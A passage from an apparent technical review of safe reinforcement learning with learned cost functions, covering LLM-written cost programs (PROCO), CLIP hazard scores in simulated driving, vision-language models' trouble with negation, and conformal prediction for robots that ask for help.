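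TTCT was tested without further training in a new environment, LavaWall, where a wall of lava with a single opening separates the agent from its reward. Policies trained there on TTCT's costs broke their rules about as rarely as policies trained on the true cost. The detector evidently still works in a new layout. But lava was among the hazards it had trained on, so the test doesn't show how TTCT would perform on an unfamiliar hazard.

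## Cost functions written as code by a language model and tested before use

TTCT learned from a simulated agent that acted at random and broke rules. People who record data on a physical robot usually prevent violations, so their recordings contain few or none. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this case called PROCO. A language model reads the rule and writes a short program that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. The program must pass a test before a policy trains on its output. Training is offline, meaning the policy learns from the recording alone and never tries an action in the real environment.

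### Why safe recordings cannot reveal a missed hazard

Suppose a recording of the small lava grid contains only walks over clear ground. An interpreter that marks the lava and one that marks nothing agree with the recording equally well. Recall is undefined (zero divided by zero) because the data contain no violations.

Researchers can infer a prohibition from safe behaviour if they make further assumptions. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the demonstrator's objective is known and that the demonstrator came close to the best permitted result. If the demonstrator takes a route worth 2 when a route worth 6 is available, something on the better route must be forbidden, although one demonstration may not show which tile. The inference fails for a clumsy operator or a half-trained policy, which may have missed the better route by mistake.

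Safe recordings can also contain states from which no policy can avoid a later violation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call these states infeasible and all others feasible. A robot sliding towards a wall breaks no rule until it hits the wall, but its state may be infeasible a second earlier. If an operator catches the robot at that moment and stops recording, the last recorded state looks safe. Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, learns to recognise infeasible states, but it relies on recordings that include violations.

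### From the rule to a program

The language model is given the rule and a description of every number in the observation, and is told to write a program that computes the cost. In a task called Push2, a robot pushes a box to a goal past four hazard zones and four pillars. The rule forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard zone or touching a pillar. For each kind of object, the robot has 16 distance readings, one per direction. An object d metres away gives a reading of (3 − d)/3, so 0.3 metres corresponds to 0.9. The program picks out the 16 hazard readings and the 16 pillar readings and returns a cost of 1 if any of them reaches the threshold for its kind of object.

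A person still has to explain which numbers in the observation describe which object, but one explanation works for every rule about the same robot and sensors. The rule must also be about something the program can calculate from the observation. PROCO's programs evaluate one observation at a time, so they can enforce a rule about past events only if the observation records those events.

The language model runs only while it writes the program. In one task, ten rounds of writing and revision took about 12 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for training the policy. SMALL needs a language model to evaluate each scene.

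### The acceptance test

PROCO tests each program in this order:

1. It runs the program on a set of at most 100 recorded transitions that are known to break the rule. The program must flag all of them.
2. It then runs the program on the safe recording. The share of safe samples flagged must fall within a chosen range, which Xue and colleagues set at 10% to 30%.
3. If the program fails either check, the language model receives the result in a sentence or two and writes another version. The limit is ten queries.
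4. If no version passes, PROCO uses the one that flags the most known violations and whose share of flagged safe samples is closest to the range.

The test sets separate limits for misses and false alarms, whereas POLCO's training error penalised both equally. The fallback is weaker, because Xue and colleagues don't state how to choose between, for example, a version that catches 99 violations and flags 45% of the safe data and one that catches 97 and flags 25%. With either version, training would start with a program already known to miss violations.

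In Push2, the language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) needed three attempts:

| Attempt | Flags a hazard zone within | Flags a pillar within | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% (too few) |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% (too many) |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | accepted |

The first program applied the hazard rule exactly as written. It must also have flagged every known violation, because it reached the check on safe data, which comes second. It failed that check because it raised too few false alarms. A program identical to the true cost would flag none of the safe samples and would fail for the same reason.

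The programs for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for walking faster, failed the other check. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation sets the cost at 1 whenever the robot's speed exceeds 2.3415. The first program started flagging speeds at 5% below the limit and caught 98 of the 100 violations. The second used a 10% margin and caught 99. The third used a 15% margin, and Xue and colleagues show no further revision.

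These misses came from the observation, not from misreading the sentence. The observation contains the torso's speed at the end of a step, which can differ from its speed during the step. A step lasts 0.008 seconds, according to *Walker2D*, Gymnasium's documentation for the underlying robot. If the robot covers 0.02 metres in that time, its average speed is 2.5 metres per second, which is over the limit. If it has slowed to 2.1 by the end, the observation shows 2.1, and only the program with the 15% margin flags the violation.

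### Why the program should mark too much

PROCO prompts the language model to write a program that is "a little more conservative" than the rule and also marks situations close to a violation. The extra marking covers gaps like the one in Walker2d and helps PROCO find infeasible states.

PROCO finds them with a dynamics model, a network trained on the recording to predict the next state from the current state and action. Predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach, so it helps if a short forecast can detect the danger. Suppose a car in a corridor moves three cells per step and can slow down by one cell per step. Once it brakes, it rolls two cells, then one, then stops. If lava is three cells ahead, the car can't avoid it, but reaches it only on the second step. If the program marks only the lava, detecting this takes a two-step forecast. If the program also marks the cell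 in front of the lava, the car enters a marked cell on the first step, so a one-step forecast is enough. But a car four cells from the lava is then also treated as unable to avoid it, although it could stop just in time.

In the main experiments, PROCO forecasts a single step. It starts from recorded states, adds random noise to the policy's actions for variety, and obtains predictions from five versions of the dynamics model. If any of the five predicted states is marked, the step counts as unsafe. PROCO then estimates a danger value for each state:

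$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s .$$

Here h is positive for a marked state and zero or negative for any other. The maximum takes the highest value of h along a path, and the minimum selects the policy that makes this value lowest. If V is positive at a state, even the best policy starting there enters a marked state, so the starting state is infeasible. The algorithm passes these values backwards along recorded steps, so a one-step forecast can reveal a marked state several steps ahead. FISOR then trains the policy to seek reward in feasible states and limit violations in infeasible ones.

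This scheme has no multiplier, but a missed hazard still does harm. If the program doesn't mark the lava, h keeps its safe value there, and the states from which the car can no longer avoid the lava also count as feasible.

### Safer policies that earn much less

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks by adding it to the offline methods FISOR, LSPC and CAPS. They removed all violations from the training recordings and kept 100 violations per task for the acceptance test. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the recordings and 1 is the highest. They divided costs by 10 and counted a task as safe if the result was at most 1, so a "safe" policy may still incur 10 units of cost per episode.

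| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC alone | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS alone | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR alone | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

Imitating the recorded safe actions gave a reward of 0.36 and a cost of 4.44, and was not safe on any task.

The paper reports that PROCO improves safety by over 400%, but this figure is 100 times the drop in the cost score. As shares of the original cost, the reductions are still large, at 79% for LSPC, 86% for CAPS and 94% for FISOR.

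The loss of reward is also large. With PROCO, FISOR's reward was below 0.1 in 9 of the 17 tasks, so many of its policies look overly cautious. Some of the lost reward could only have been earned by breaking the rules. Xue and colleagues did not train a policy with the simulator's true cost instead of the program's, which would have shown how much reward was lost to the deliberate false alarms.

They did remove parts of the system, using FISOR with PROCO as the starting point:

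| Version | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| No request for a conservative program | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 |
| No test or feedback | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 |
| No dynamics model | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 |

More attempts at the program also lowered the average cost, which was 1.35 with at most one round of feedback, 0.90 with five and 0.60 with ten. Results for single tasks are much noisier, since each is an average over three training runs. In one task, where a simulated car pushes a box, the cost was 3.77 with five rounds and 0.04 with ten.

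The benefit of the extra marking depends on the task. Without the request for a conservative program, the cost in the same car task rose from 0.04 to 3.00. For HalfCheetah, another walking robot, the cost was zero either way, but the reward was 0.81 without the request and 0.48 with it. The deliberate false alarms therefore reduced the reward by about 40% there, with no measured gain in safety. A single range of 10% to 30% is too crude for every task. The right share also depends on how close the recorded behaviour came to the hazards. If the operators always kept well away, a sensible margin might flag only 1% of their data and would fail the test until it was widened.

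Forecasting further ahead raised the average cost from 0.60 with one-step forecasts to 0.87 with two steps and 4.41 with five. Nearly all the increase came from tasks in which a robot steers around objects, where the dynamics model is less accurate. This supports the reasoning behind the corridor example, since a wider marked area reduces the need for long forecasts.

PROCO does not always make a policy safer. On Walker2d, LSPC alone had a cost of 0.00 and a reward of 0.80, but with PROCO its cost rose to 2.08 and its reward fell to 0.50. CAPS also got worse on both measures, and its cost rose from 0.39 to 2.83. Xue and colleagues prove that adding PROCO cannot make a recorded state look feasible if the original method judged it infeasible. The proof covers only estimates for recorded states, and a trained policy can still behave worse in other states. Xue and colleagues do not explain the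 Walker2d results.

### What zero misses in 100 samples can prove

Suppose a program misses a share m of all violations. If the 100 test samples are independent and representative, the chance that it flags every one is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. At m = 2.95% this chance is 5%, and for larger m it is smaller still. A perfect score therefore puts the miss rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm:

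$$m_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n},$$

where n is the number of samples and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 10 samples the limit is 26%, and with 300 it is 1%. Carter and Woolson also repeat an older warning that a diagnostic test with no observed misses can inspire unreasonable optimism, especially when the sample is small.

Even a 3% miss rate is high when the agent seeks out misses. On the earlier grid with 20 shortcuts, that rate would leave at least one shortcut open about 46% of the time.

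The 3% limit also assumes that the samples are independent. If the 100 transitions come from 10 incidents, each recorded over 10 consecutive steps, they may provide little more information than 10 independent samples, which would raise the limit towards 26%. The samples may also be unrepresentative, because they show how earlier policies broke the rule, and the new policy may break it in other ways.

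The test has a more serious gap when the samples leave out a kind of hazard. In Push1, a simpler version of Push2, the robot has the same readings, but Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* specifies no cost for touching the pillar. The language model can therefore learn that pillars matter in Push2 only from the written rule. If all 100 violations involved hazard zones, a program that ignored pillars could get a perfect score. If 10 of them involved pillars, the miss rate for pillars could still be as high as 26%. The test does work well against gross errors in the kinds of hazard it covers. A program that read the box's distances as the hazards' would probably miss many of the known violations and fail. PROCO tests each program on violations of its own rule, so averaging over many rules can't hide such an error.

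Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee too. If ten programs are written in advance and run on the same test, and any one that passes is acceptable, the limit rises from 3% to about 5%. In PROCO, however, the language model revises each program in response to the last result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that reusing a test set in this way can produce a good score on that set without equally good performance elsewhere. The risk is smaller when the feedback reveals little about the test set, and PROCO's feedback on violations is only a percentage. For Walker2d, the 3% limit still holds because each revision only widened the margin. If a narrow margin catches all 100 samples, every wider margin does too, so the extra attempts give a bad program no extra chance of passing. When a revision changes the program's logic,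 testing the final program on a fresh set of violations would restore the limit.

Xue and colleagues treat the set of known violations as optional. Without it, the only remaining check is on safe data, which cannot detect missed violations. A program that confused hazard zones with the box might flag 20% of the safe samples and still pass, even if it marked no hazards. The version with no test or feedback dropped both checks, so it doesn't show how well the safe-data check would work alone.

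## Image-based hazard scores in simulated driving

PROCO's programs work on sensor readings, and a person has to explain which reading describes which object. Camera images come without such an explanation, but CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, can compare an image directly with a sentence. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. The score of a frame against a sentence is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the measure Lou and colleagues applied to pairs of texts. A frame in which a car is close to a wall should therefore score higher against "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" than a frame of open track.

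Lou and colleagues' text detector needed a hand-written descriptor, which could leave out a hazard. CLIP needs no descriptor, but someone still has to choose the sentences it compares with images, and these can also leave out a hazard. *VLM-RL* (2024) trained driving agents on CLIP scores and reports that, because its sentences were mainly about collisions, the scores did not properly reflect a car leaving the road.

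*LORD* (2024) scores frames only against a hazard sentence, "a collision is happening", because "drive safely" is too vague to recognise in an image. According to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), hazard sentences alone gave agents too little incentive to drive. Tetteh and Fleming use both hazard and safe-driving sentences and keep their scores separate.

### A reward bonus and a term in the multiplier

Each simulator has four safe sentences, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and four hazard sentences. CLIP itself stays fixed. The policy acts on a list of numbers and never receives the images, which serve only to produce scores during training. Tetteh and Fleming average the cosines within each group, giving u⁺ for the safe sentences and u⁻ for the hazards, and rescale each average to lie between 0 and 1:

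$$s^{+} = \frac{u^{+}+1}{2}, \qquad s^{-} = \frac{u^{-}+1}{2}.$$

The safe score s⁺ adds a bonus to the reward at every step:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + 0.1\,\kappa_t\, s^{+}_t, \qquad \kappa_t = \big|\,2\sigma\big(100\,(u^{+}_t-u^{-}_t)\big)-1\,\big|,$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The factor κ is a confidence gate, which shrinks the bonus when the two groups match the frame about equally well. A difference of 0.036 gives κ = 0.95. Because of the absolute value, a difference of −0.036 gives the same result, so a frame that clearly resembles the hazard sentences also opens the gate.

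The hazard score s⁻ goes into the multiplier update. The multiplier responds to

$$(J_C - 25) + 0.01\,(\bar s^{-} - 0.5),$$

where 25 is the budget and s̄⁻ is the average hazard score over a round of training. J_C is the simulator's true collision cost, which stays in place throughout. CLIP therefore supplements the true cost here, whereas the interpreters in earlier sections replaced it. A hazard that CLIP misses still raises J_C once the car hits it, and the true cost also provides a standard for checking the scores.

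### Fewer catastrophes on one setting, more on another

Tetteh and Fleming compared this method with PPO-Lagrangian on the driving simulator MetaDrive and on a Bullet Safety-Gym task in which a car drives to a goal among hazards. MetaDrive's Hard setting has the largest map and the densest traffic. An episode counts as a catastrophe if its true cost exceeds 100, four times the budget. The intervals come from resampling the training runs.

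| Setting | Runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to +1.9) |

On Hard, the CLIP version had fewer catastrophes in nine of ten matched pairs of runs. On Easy, it had more in all three pairs, but three are too few for a reliable interval.

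Tetteh and Fleming trained five more CLIP runs per setting. A planned change to the gate did not take effect, so these runs repeated the earlier configuration and show how much the results vary by chance. The catastrophe rates were 25.2% on Easy, 21.2% on Medium and 27.6% on Hard, where the improvement was only 4 points. Pooling all 15 Hard runs gives about 22%, still below the 31.6% without CLIP. Pooling all eight Easy runs gives 28%, twice the rate without CLIP.

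Changing the sentences made little difference. With two generic sentences, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", the rate was 22.2% on Hard and 26.0% on Easy. With sentences about specific manoeuvres, it was 20.4% and 23.3%. The direction of both effects therefore looks fairly robust, but the wording should have mattered more if CLIP had helped by recognising particular hazards. The test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so these figures don't measure how the policies would handle unfamiliar roads.

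### No warning before a collision

A hazard score would be most useful if it rose before the car hit anything, because the true cost is recorded only on contact. In this design, the multiplier could not have used such a warning, even from a perfect detector, because each update averages the score over the episodes in a round of 20,000 steps, which discards the order of events.

The hazard score also had almost no weight. On FormulaOne, a simulated race track, it averaged 0.624, so its term in the update was 0.01 × 0.124, or about 0.001. The true cost typically differed from the budget by about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the recorded updates, removing the hazard term never changed the multiplier by more than 0.00036.

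The score hardly varied, so a larger weight would not have made it informative. Over about 180,000 steps, its standard deviation was 0.0065 and its lowest value was 0.594. If the score had replaced the true cost, every 1,000-step episode would have had a total cost of roughly 600 whatever the car did. The multiplier would have risen without giving the agent much reason to prefer one route over another.

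To test for advance warning of contact, Tetteh and Fleming took steps on which the car was not touching anything and checked whether contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps last 1.6 seconds). They used 180 episodes from policies trained with CLIP and 180 from policies trained without it. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a step soon followed by contact scores higher than one that isn't. The last column standardises each signal within its episode, which removes differences between whole episodes.

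| Signal | Area, raw | Area, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard score | 0.199–0.452 | 0.348–0.462 |
| Safe score | 0.149–0.398 | 0.322–0.465 |
| Safe minus hazard | 0.173–0.320 | 0.356–0.493 |
| Confidence gate | 0.172–0.320 | 0.371–0.497 |
| Number of steps elapsed | 0.512–0.614 | same |

The hazard score's area was below 0.5 at every horizon, while a useful score would have an area well above 0.5. Frames shortly before a collision therefore resembled the hazard sentences less than other frames did. The number of steps since the start of the episode predicted collisions better than the score did.

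For the safe score, a fall would be the warning, so its standardised areas are read in reverse. They then range from 0.535 to 0.678, which leaves room for a weak signal. Tetteh and Fleming had set their criterion only for the gate, which needed a standardised area of at least 0.60 at 20 or 40 steps. Even in reverse, the gate reached only 0.581 at those horizons. The safe and hazard scores fell together, perhaps because a barrier filling the view makes a frame less similar to any sentence about a racecar. That would be a crude cue with little connection to understanding the hazard sentence.

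CLIP did somewhat better at recognising a collision in progress. On an easier level of the track, the car was in contact on 83 of 25,000 frames. With the gate recalibrated on those same 25,000 frames, a threshold of 0.2 caught 99% of the contact frames, but precision was below 2%, with more than 4,000 false alarms for about 82 correct detections. An agent trained on these flags alone would be penalised mostly for permitted driving.

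One likely reason for the missing warning is that a single frame doesn't show motion. A car parked a metre from a wall can look the same as one about to hit it. *DriveVLM-RL* argues that single-frame CLIP scores cannot capture how a traffic scene is developing. Systems built to anticipate crashes learn from video instead. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) credits the success of one such system, trained on 40,000 dashcam clips, to learning the motion patterns that precede a collision. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes how some benchmarks test these systems' predictions at several intervals before the event. Researchers could test a hazard score the same way before training any agent on it. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure lead time on MetaDrive, so a warning there remains possible.

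### Low cost from cars that hardly drive

A car can avoid collisions by staying parked. On MetaDrive Hard, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. These episodes were concentrated in two of the ten training runs. None of them can be a catastrophe, so they lower the catastrophe rate automatically. Leaving them out raises the rate from 19.4% to about 27% (19.4/71.4) with CLIP and from 31.6% to about 33% (31.6/94.8) without it, which shrinks the gap from 12 points to 6. This correction is rough because the cars may have stopped in the scenarios where driving was most dangerous.

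Across 36 MetaDrive runs, average return and average cost had a correlation of −0.995, so return in this simulator mostly repeats the information in the cost. The improvement in average return on Hard, from −653 to −468, therefore does not establish that the cars with CLIP drove better. Progress needs a separate measure, such as distance along the route or the share of trips completed.

The bonus may have encouraged idling. The gate was almost fully open on sampled Hard frames, with median values of 0.90 to 0.98, and the safe score stayed near 0.62. The agent therefore received about 0.06 per step almost regardless of what it did, or up to about 60 over 1,000 steps. If an episode ends when the car arrives, this bonus rewards taking longer. Training an agent with a constant bonus of the same size would test this explanation. However, the explanation doesn't account for the extra catastrophes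 on Easy.

The problem is clearer in FormulaOne. Its route has seven stages, and no policy completed even one in 1,000 test episodes. Net progress is how much closer the car came to its current goal, in the simulator's units of distance. The last column is the cost divided by net progress.

| Method | True cost | Net progress | Cost per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 342.0 | 2.29 | 149 |
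| PPO-Lagrangian, no CLIP | 85.8 | 1.05 | 82 |
| CLIP bonus only | 21.6 | 0.57 | 38 |
| CLIP bonus and multiplier term | 22.6 | 0.55 | 41 |
| The same with a recalibrated gate | 15.7 | 0.40 | 40 |

The version in the last row is the safest by cost alone, but it also made the least progress, and its cost per unit of progress is about the same as in the two rows above it. Average cost and average progress had a correlation of 0.991 across the six methods that Tetteh and Fleming compared in this way.

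The table doesn't prove that CLIP made driving safer per unit of distance either, because the PPO-Lagrangian agents in it used different training settings. In a separate test, the agents with CLIP and the recalibrated gate had catastrophes in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 18.3% for those PPO-Lagrangian agents and 2.5% for two PPO-Lagrangian runs with closely matched settings. Whether CLIP appears to help or harm therefore depends on which PPO-Lagrangian agents it is compared with.

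This kind of timidity can be hard to see in the training log. In the earlier lava example, a timid policy was easy to spot because its return fell to zero. Here the logged return includes the CLIP bonus. One FormulaOne method logged an average return of 63.9, but 63.6 of that was bonus, so the agents had earned almost nothing for driving. Detecting this from the log would require recording the task reward separately.

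### When the description itself contains "not"

A prohibition such as "do not hit the barrier" has to become a description of the hazard before CLIP can score frames against it. A model that ignores "not" does little harm here, since the prohibition and the hazard then get similar scores. Ignoring a negation does more harm when the description itself needs one, as in one of the safe sentences for FormulaOne, "the car is driving efficiently without collisions". If CLIP ignores "without", a frame of a collision may match this sentence well and earn a bonus.

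Some hazards come from something missing. In *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,118 images with captions that describe dangers entirely through negations, such as an angle grinder without its protective guard. Suppose the rule is "do not use the grinder without its guard", and the interpreter scores frames by how well they match "a grinder with no guard". A model that overlooks "no" will give the higher score to a grinder that has a guard, so it will miss the hazard and raise a false alarm on the safe tool.

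CLIP makes this mistake often. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on choosing the correct description of an image from four. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer stated what the image contained, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP tended to choose sentences denying an object that was in the image, because "a dog" and "no dog" have nearly the same embedding. Larger models did no better. Further training on millions of captions with negations raised CLIP's overall accuracy on another set from 39.2% to 54.4%.

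Models that answer questions about images also have difficulty with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them, and the best fell from 92.2% on ordinary two-choice questions to 72.7% on negated versions. Humans scored 89% on a sample of the negated questions. Those models are now old, so the result is only weak evidence about the strongest ones of late 2026.

Newer image-text encoders of CLIP's kind have not solved the problem. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, found that two versions of SigLIP 2 scored only 25% and 27% on a four-choice test, about the same as guessing. Their remedy is to ask only about things that might be present. For "no toaster", the method measures the evidence e that a toaster is in the image and reflects it around a reference value c:

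$$\text{score}(\text{"no toaster"}) = 2c - e .$$

With c = 0.267, strong evidence of 0.30 gives a score of 0.234, and weak evidence of 0.22 gives 0.314, so the image without a visible toaster now correctly scores higher. This change raised the overall accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 39.3% to 70.3%. A version that also compares the four answers with each other reached 78.7%, but a constraint interpreter has no list of alternatives to compare.

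The remedy works for missing objects but less clearly for other negations. "A skier not looking at the camera" denies an action, and finding the skier and the camera doesn't show whether the sentence is true. On a two-choice test that included negated actions and relations, accuracy rose from 58.0% to at most 64.1%, and the gain could be due to chance. Many driving rules are about relations, such as not following another car too closely. Even for objects, the method can mistake weak evidence for absence. If the worker's arm hides the grinder's guard, the method may treat the guard as missing and raise a false alarm.

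## Letting the agent act on the interpreter's uncertainty

An interpreter may be uncertain because a worker's arm hides a grinder's guard, or because a sentence leaves open whether "it" means the lava or the water. A cost map of zeros and ones cannot represent that uncertainty. Some of the interpreters described so far produce graded outputs. POLCO's gives each cell a probability, and Lou and colleagues' gives each scene a similarity score, although a similarity of 0.46 does not mean a 46% chance of a violation. Reducing these numbers to 0 or 1 erases the difference between a tile that was nearly flagged and one that was not close to being flagged.

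### Three ways to turn a doubt into a cost

If three of ten differently trained interpreters classify the lava tile on the small grid as forbidden, its estimated chance of being forbidden is 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the tile's cost is 0. Its expected cost is 0.3, and its worst-case cost, the highest that any interpreter assigns, is 1.

The budget is now 0.1. The short route over the tile still returns 6, and the long route still returns 2. After each episode, the multiplier λ changes by 0.1 × (recorded cost − 0.1).

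| Recorded cost of a crossing | First switch to the long route | Share of later episodes on the short route | Average return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff: 0 | never | all | 6 |
| Expected: 0.3 | after about 670 episodes | one in three | 3.3 |
| Worst case: 1 | after about 45 episodes | one in ten | 2.4 |

With the expected cost, the short route scores 6 − 0.3λ, so the agent switches to the long route once λ passes 13.3. But the long route has zero cost, which is below the budget, so λ falls and the agent soon crosses again. Each crossing raises λ by 0.02 and each detour lowers it by 0.01, so the agent settles on two detours per crossing. With the worst-case cost, it settles on nine detours per crossing. Both agents use the whole budget because it limits only their average cost.

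The tile really is lava, so the expected-cost agent breaks the rule 0.33 times per episode, more than three times the budget. Across many grids, it meets the budget on average if the interpreters are calibrated, meaning that 30 of every 100 tiles with a score of 0.3 are forbidden. Crossing each tile a third of the time then averages 0.1 violations per episode. But all those violations fall in the 30 grids where the tile is forbidden. The worst-case agent keeps to the budget in those 30 grids and gives up 3.6 points of return per episode in the other 70, where the tile is harmless.

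### Doubt about what the designer left out

Ten interpreters can disagree about a hazard only if at least one of them recognises it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deals with hazards the designer never considered. Its method starts from a reward function rather than text. It treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence, from the setting where she tested it, about what she wanted.

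In their grid world, Lavaland, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and her reward function doesn't penalise lava. The test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The method assumes that she probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour on the training map:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

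Here w̃ lists the weights the designer wrote for each kind of terrain, and w is a guess at the weights she meant. φ̃ is how much of each terrain a robot following w̃ encounters in training, and β is her assumed skill at choosing weights. Since the training map has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and every possible weight on lava fits her choice equally well. The robot therefore treats whether lava is bad as uncertain.

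To use this knowledge, the robot draws a sample of plausible weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and picks the path ξ that does best when each step counts at its worst value:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{t}\ \min_{i}\ w_i^{\top}\phi(s_t),$$

where φ(s) describes the terrain at state s. Suppose three samples put the value of lava at −8, 0 and +8. The average is 0, so a robot planning on the average would walk straight across. The worst value is −8, so the cautious robot goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this as the reason for not planning on expected reward, which uses only the mean and ignores the spread.

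They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. Their method reliably avoided lava when the robot could sense each terrain type directly, and did about as well when the robot received 50 raw numbers per tile and had no label for lava. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every tile into grass, dirt or target and the designer based her reward on the sorted tiles. The method then had to find weights on the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's output, and estimate how uncertain those weights were. A robot that took the reward literally also did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava tile as target. An interpreter that outputs only 0 or 1 carries a similar risk, because a planner that receives only that output has no information about whether a tile looked strange.

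The same reasoning could apply to written rules. If someone writes "stay off the lava" after seeing only maps with lava and grass, the sentence is not evidence that acid is permitted. But a robot that avoids everything its designer left out also avoids good things, such as "a giant pot of gold", an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to using this uncertainty well.

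### Conformal prediction and robots that ask

Asking about everything would make the agent useless, so it needs a rule for when to ask. Conformal prediction provides one by replacing the interpreter's single best reading with a set of readings, which is statistically guaranteed to contain the correct one at a rate the designer chooses.

1. Collect rules whose correct reading somebody knows, and note the probability the interpreter gave that reading. Suppose nine rules yield 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10.
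2. Choose a target rate, say 80%. Multiply it by the number of rules plus one, which gives 8, and take the eighth-highest probability, 0.35, as the cutoff.
3. For a new rule, keep every reading with a probability of at least 0.35. If the interpreter gives "avoid lava" 0.55, "avoid water" 0.40 and "avoid both" 0.05, it keeps lava and water.
4. If one reading remains, act on it. If several remain, ask a person.

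In general, with N known cases, an allowed error rate ε and probabilities p, the set of readings is

$$C(x) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge 1-\hat q\,\},$$

where q̂ is the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest value of 1 − p(correct reading) among the known cases. The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new rule comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its correct reading is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, it reaches the cutoff.

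The argument holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate. A poor interpreter gets a lower cutoff, larger sets and more questions. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, saw this when they applied the method to robots that follow spoken-style instructions. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability, and the robot asks for help if more than one passes the cutoff. For example, "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with the language model PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others. The plan was right 87% of the time with either model.

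Calibration used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. A robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of trials, against a target of 75%, and asked at least once in 92% of them. When it never asked, it completed 38%.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen test, 87% of plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.
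- It assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the language model mentions every relevant object. A hazard missing from the scene description stays missing.
- It is an average over cases. If 5% of rules set a minimum distance and the interpreter misreads them all, a 90% guarantee can still hold.
- It fails if the new cases differ from the calibration cases.

A guarantee for single tiles is much weaker than it sounds when the agent seeks reward. If an interpreter covers each lava tile with 90% probability, independently of the others, the grid with 20 shortcuts has at least one open shortcut 88% of the time. The guarantee would have to hold for all the tiles at once.

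### Calibrated hazard labels

Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrate the whole map this way in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*. Their robot has to keep 4 metres from people and 0.5 metres from trees, and it estimates what occupies each cell from camera images, not from text. They recorded the worst labelling error along ten paths in each of 50 calibration environments. The cutoff they derived from these errors is meant to cover every cell on the map at once. If a cell might be either a person or a tree, the robot keeps the larger distance.

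With a target of 90%, the sets contained the right label for every observed cell in 90% of 61 test environments. The robot completed 97% of its missions, compared with 66% when it used only the most likely label, which was often "tree" for a person half hidden by trees. However, its paths were 47% longer. When the test environments had different numbers of trees and dim light, the share in which the sets contained every right label fell to 80%, but the robot still completed 93% of its missions.

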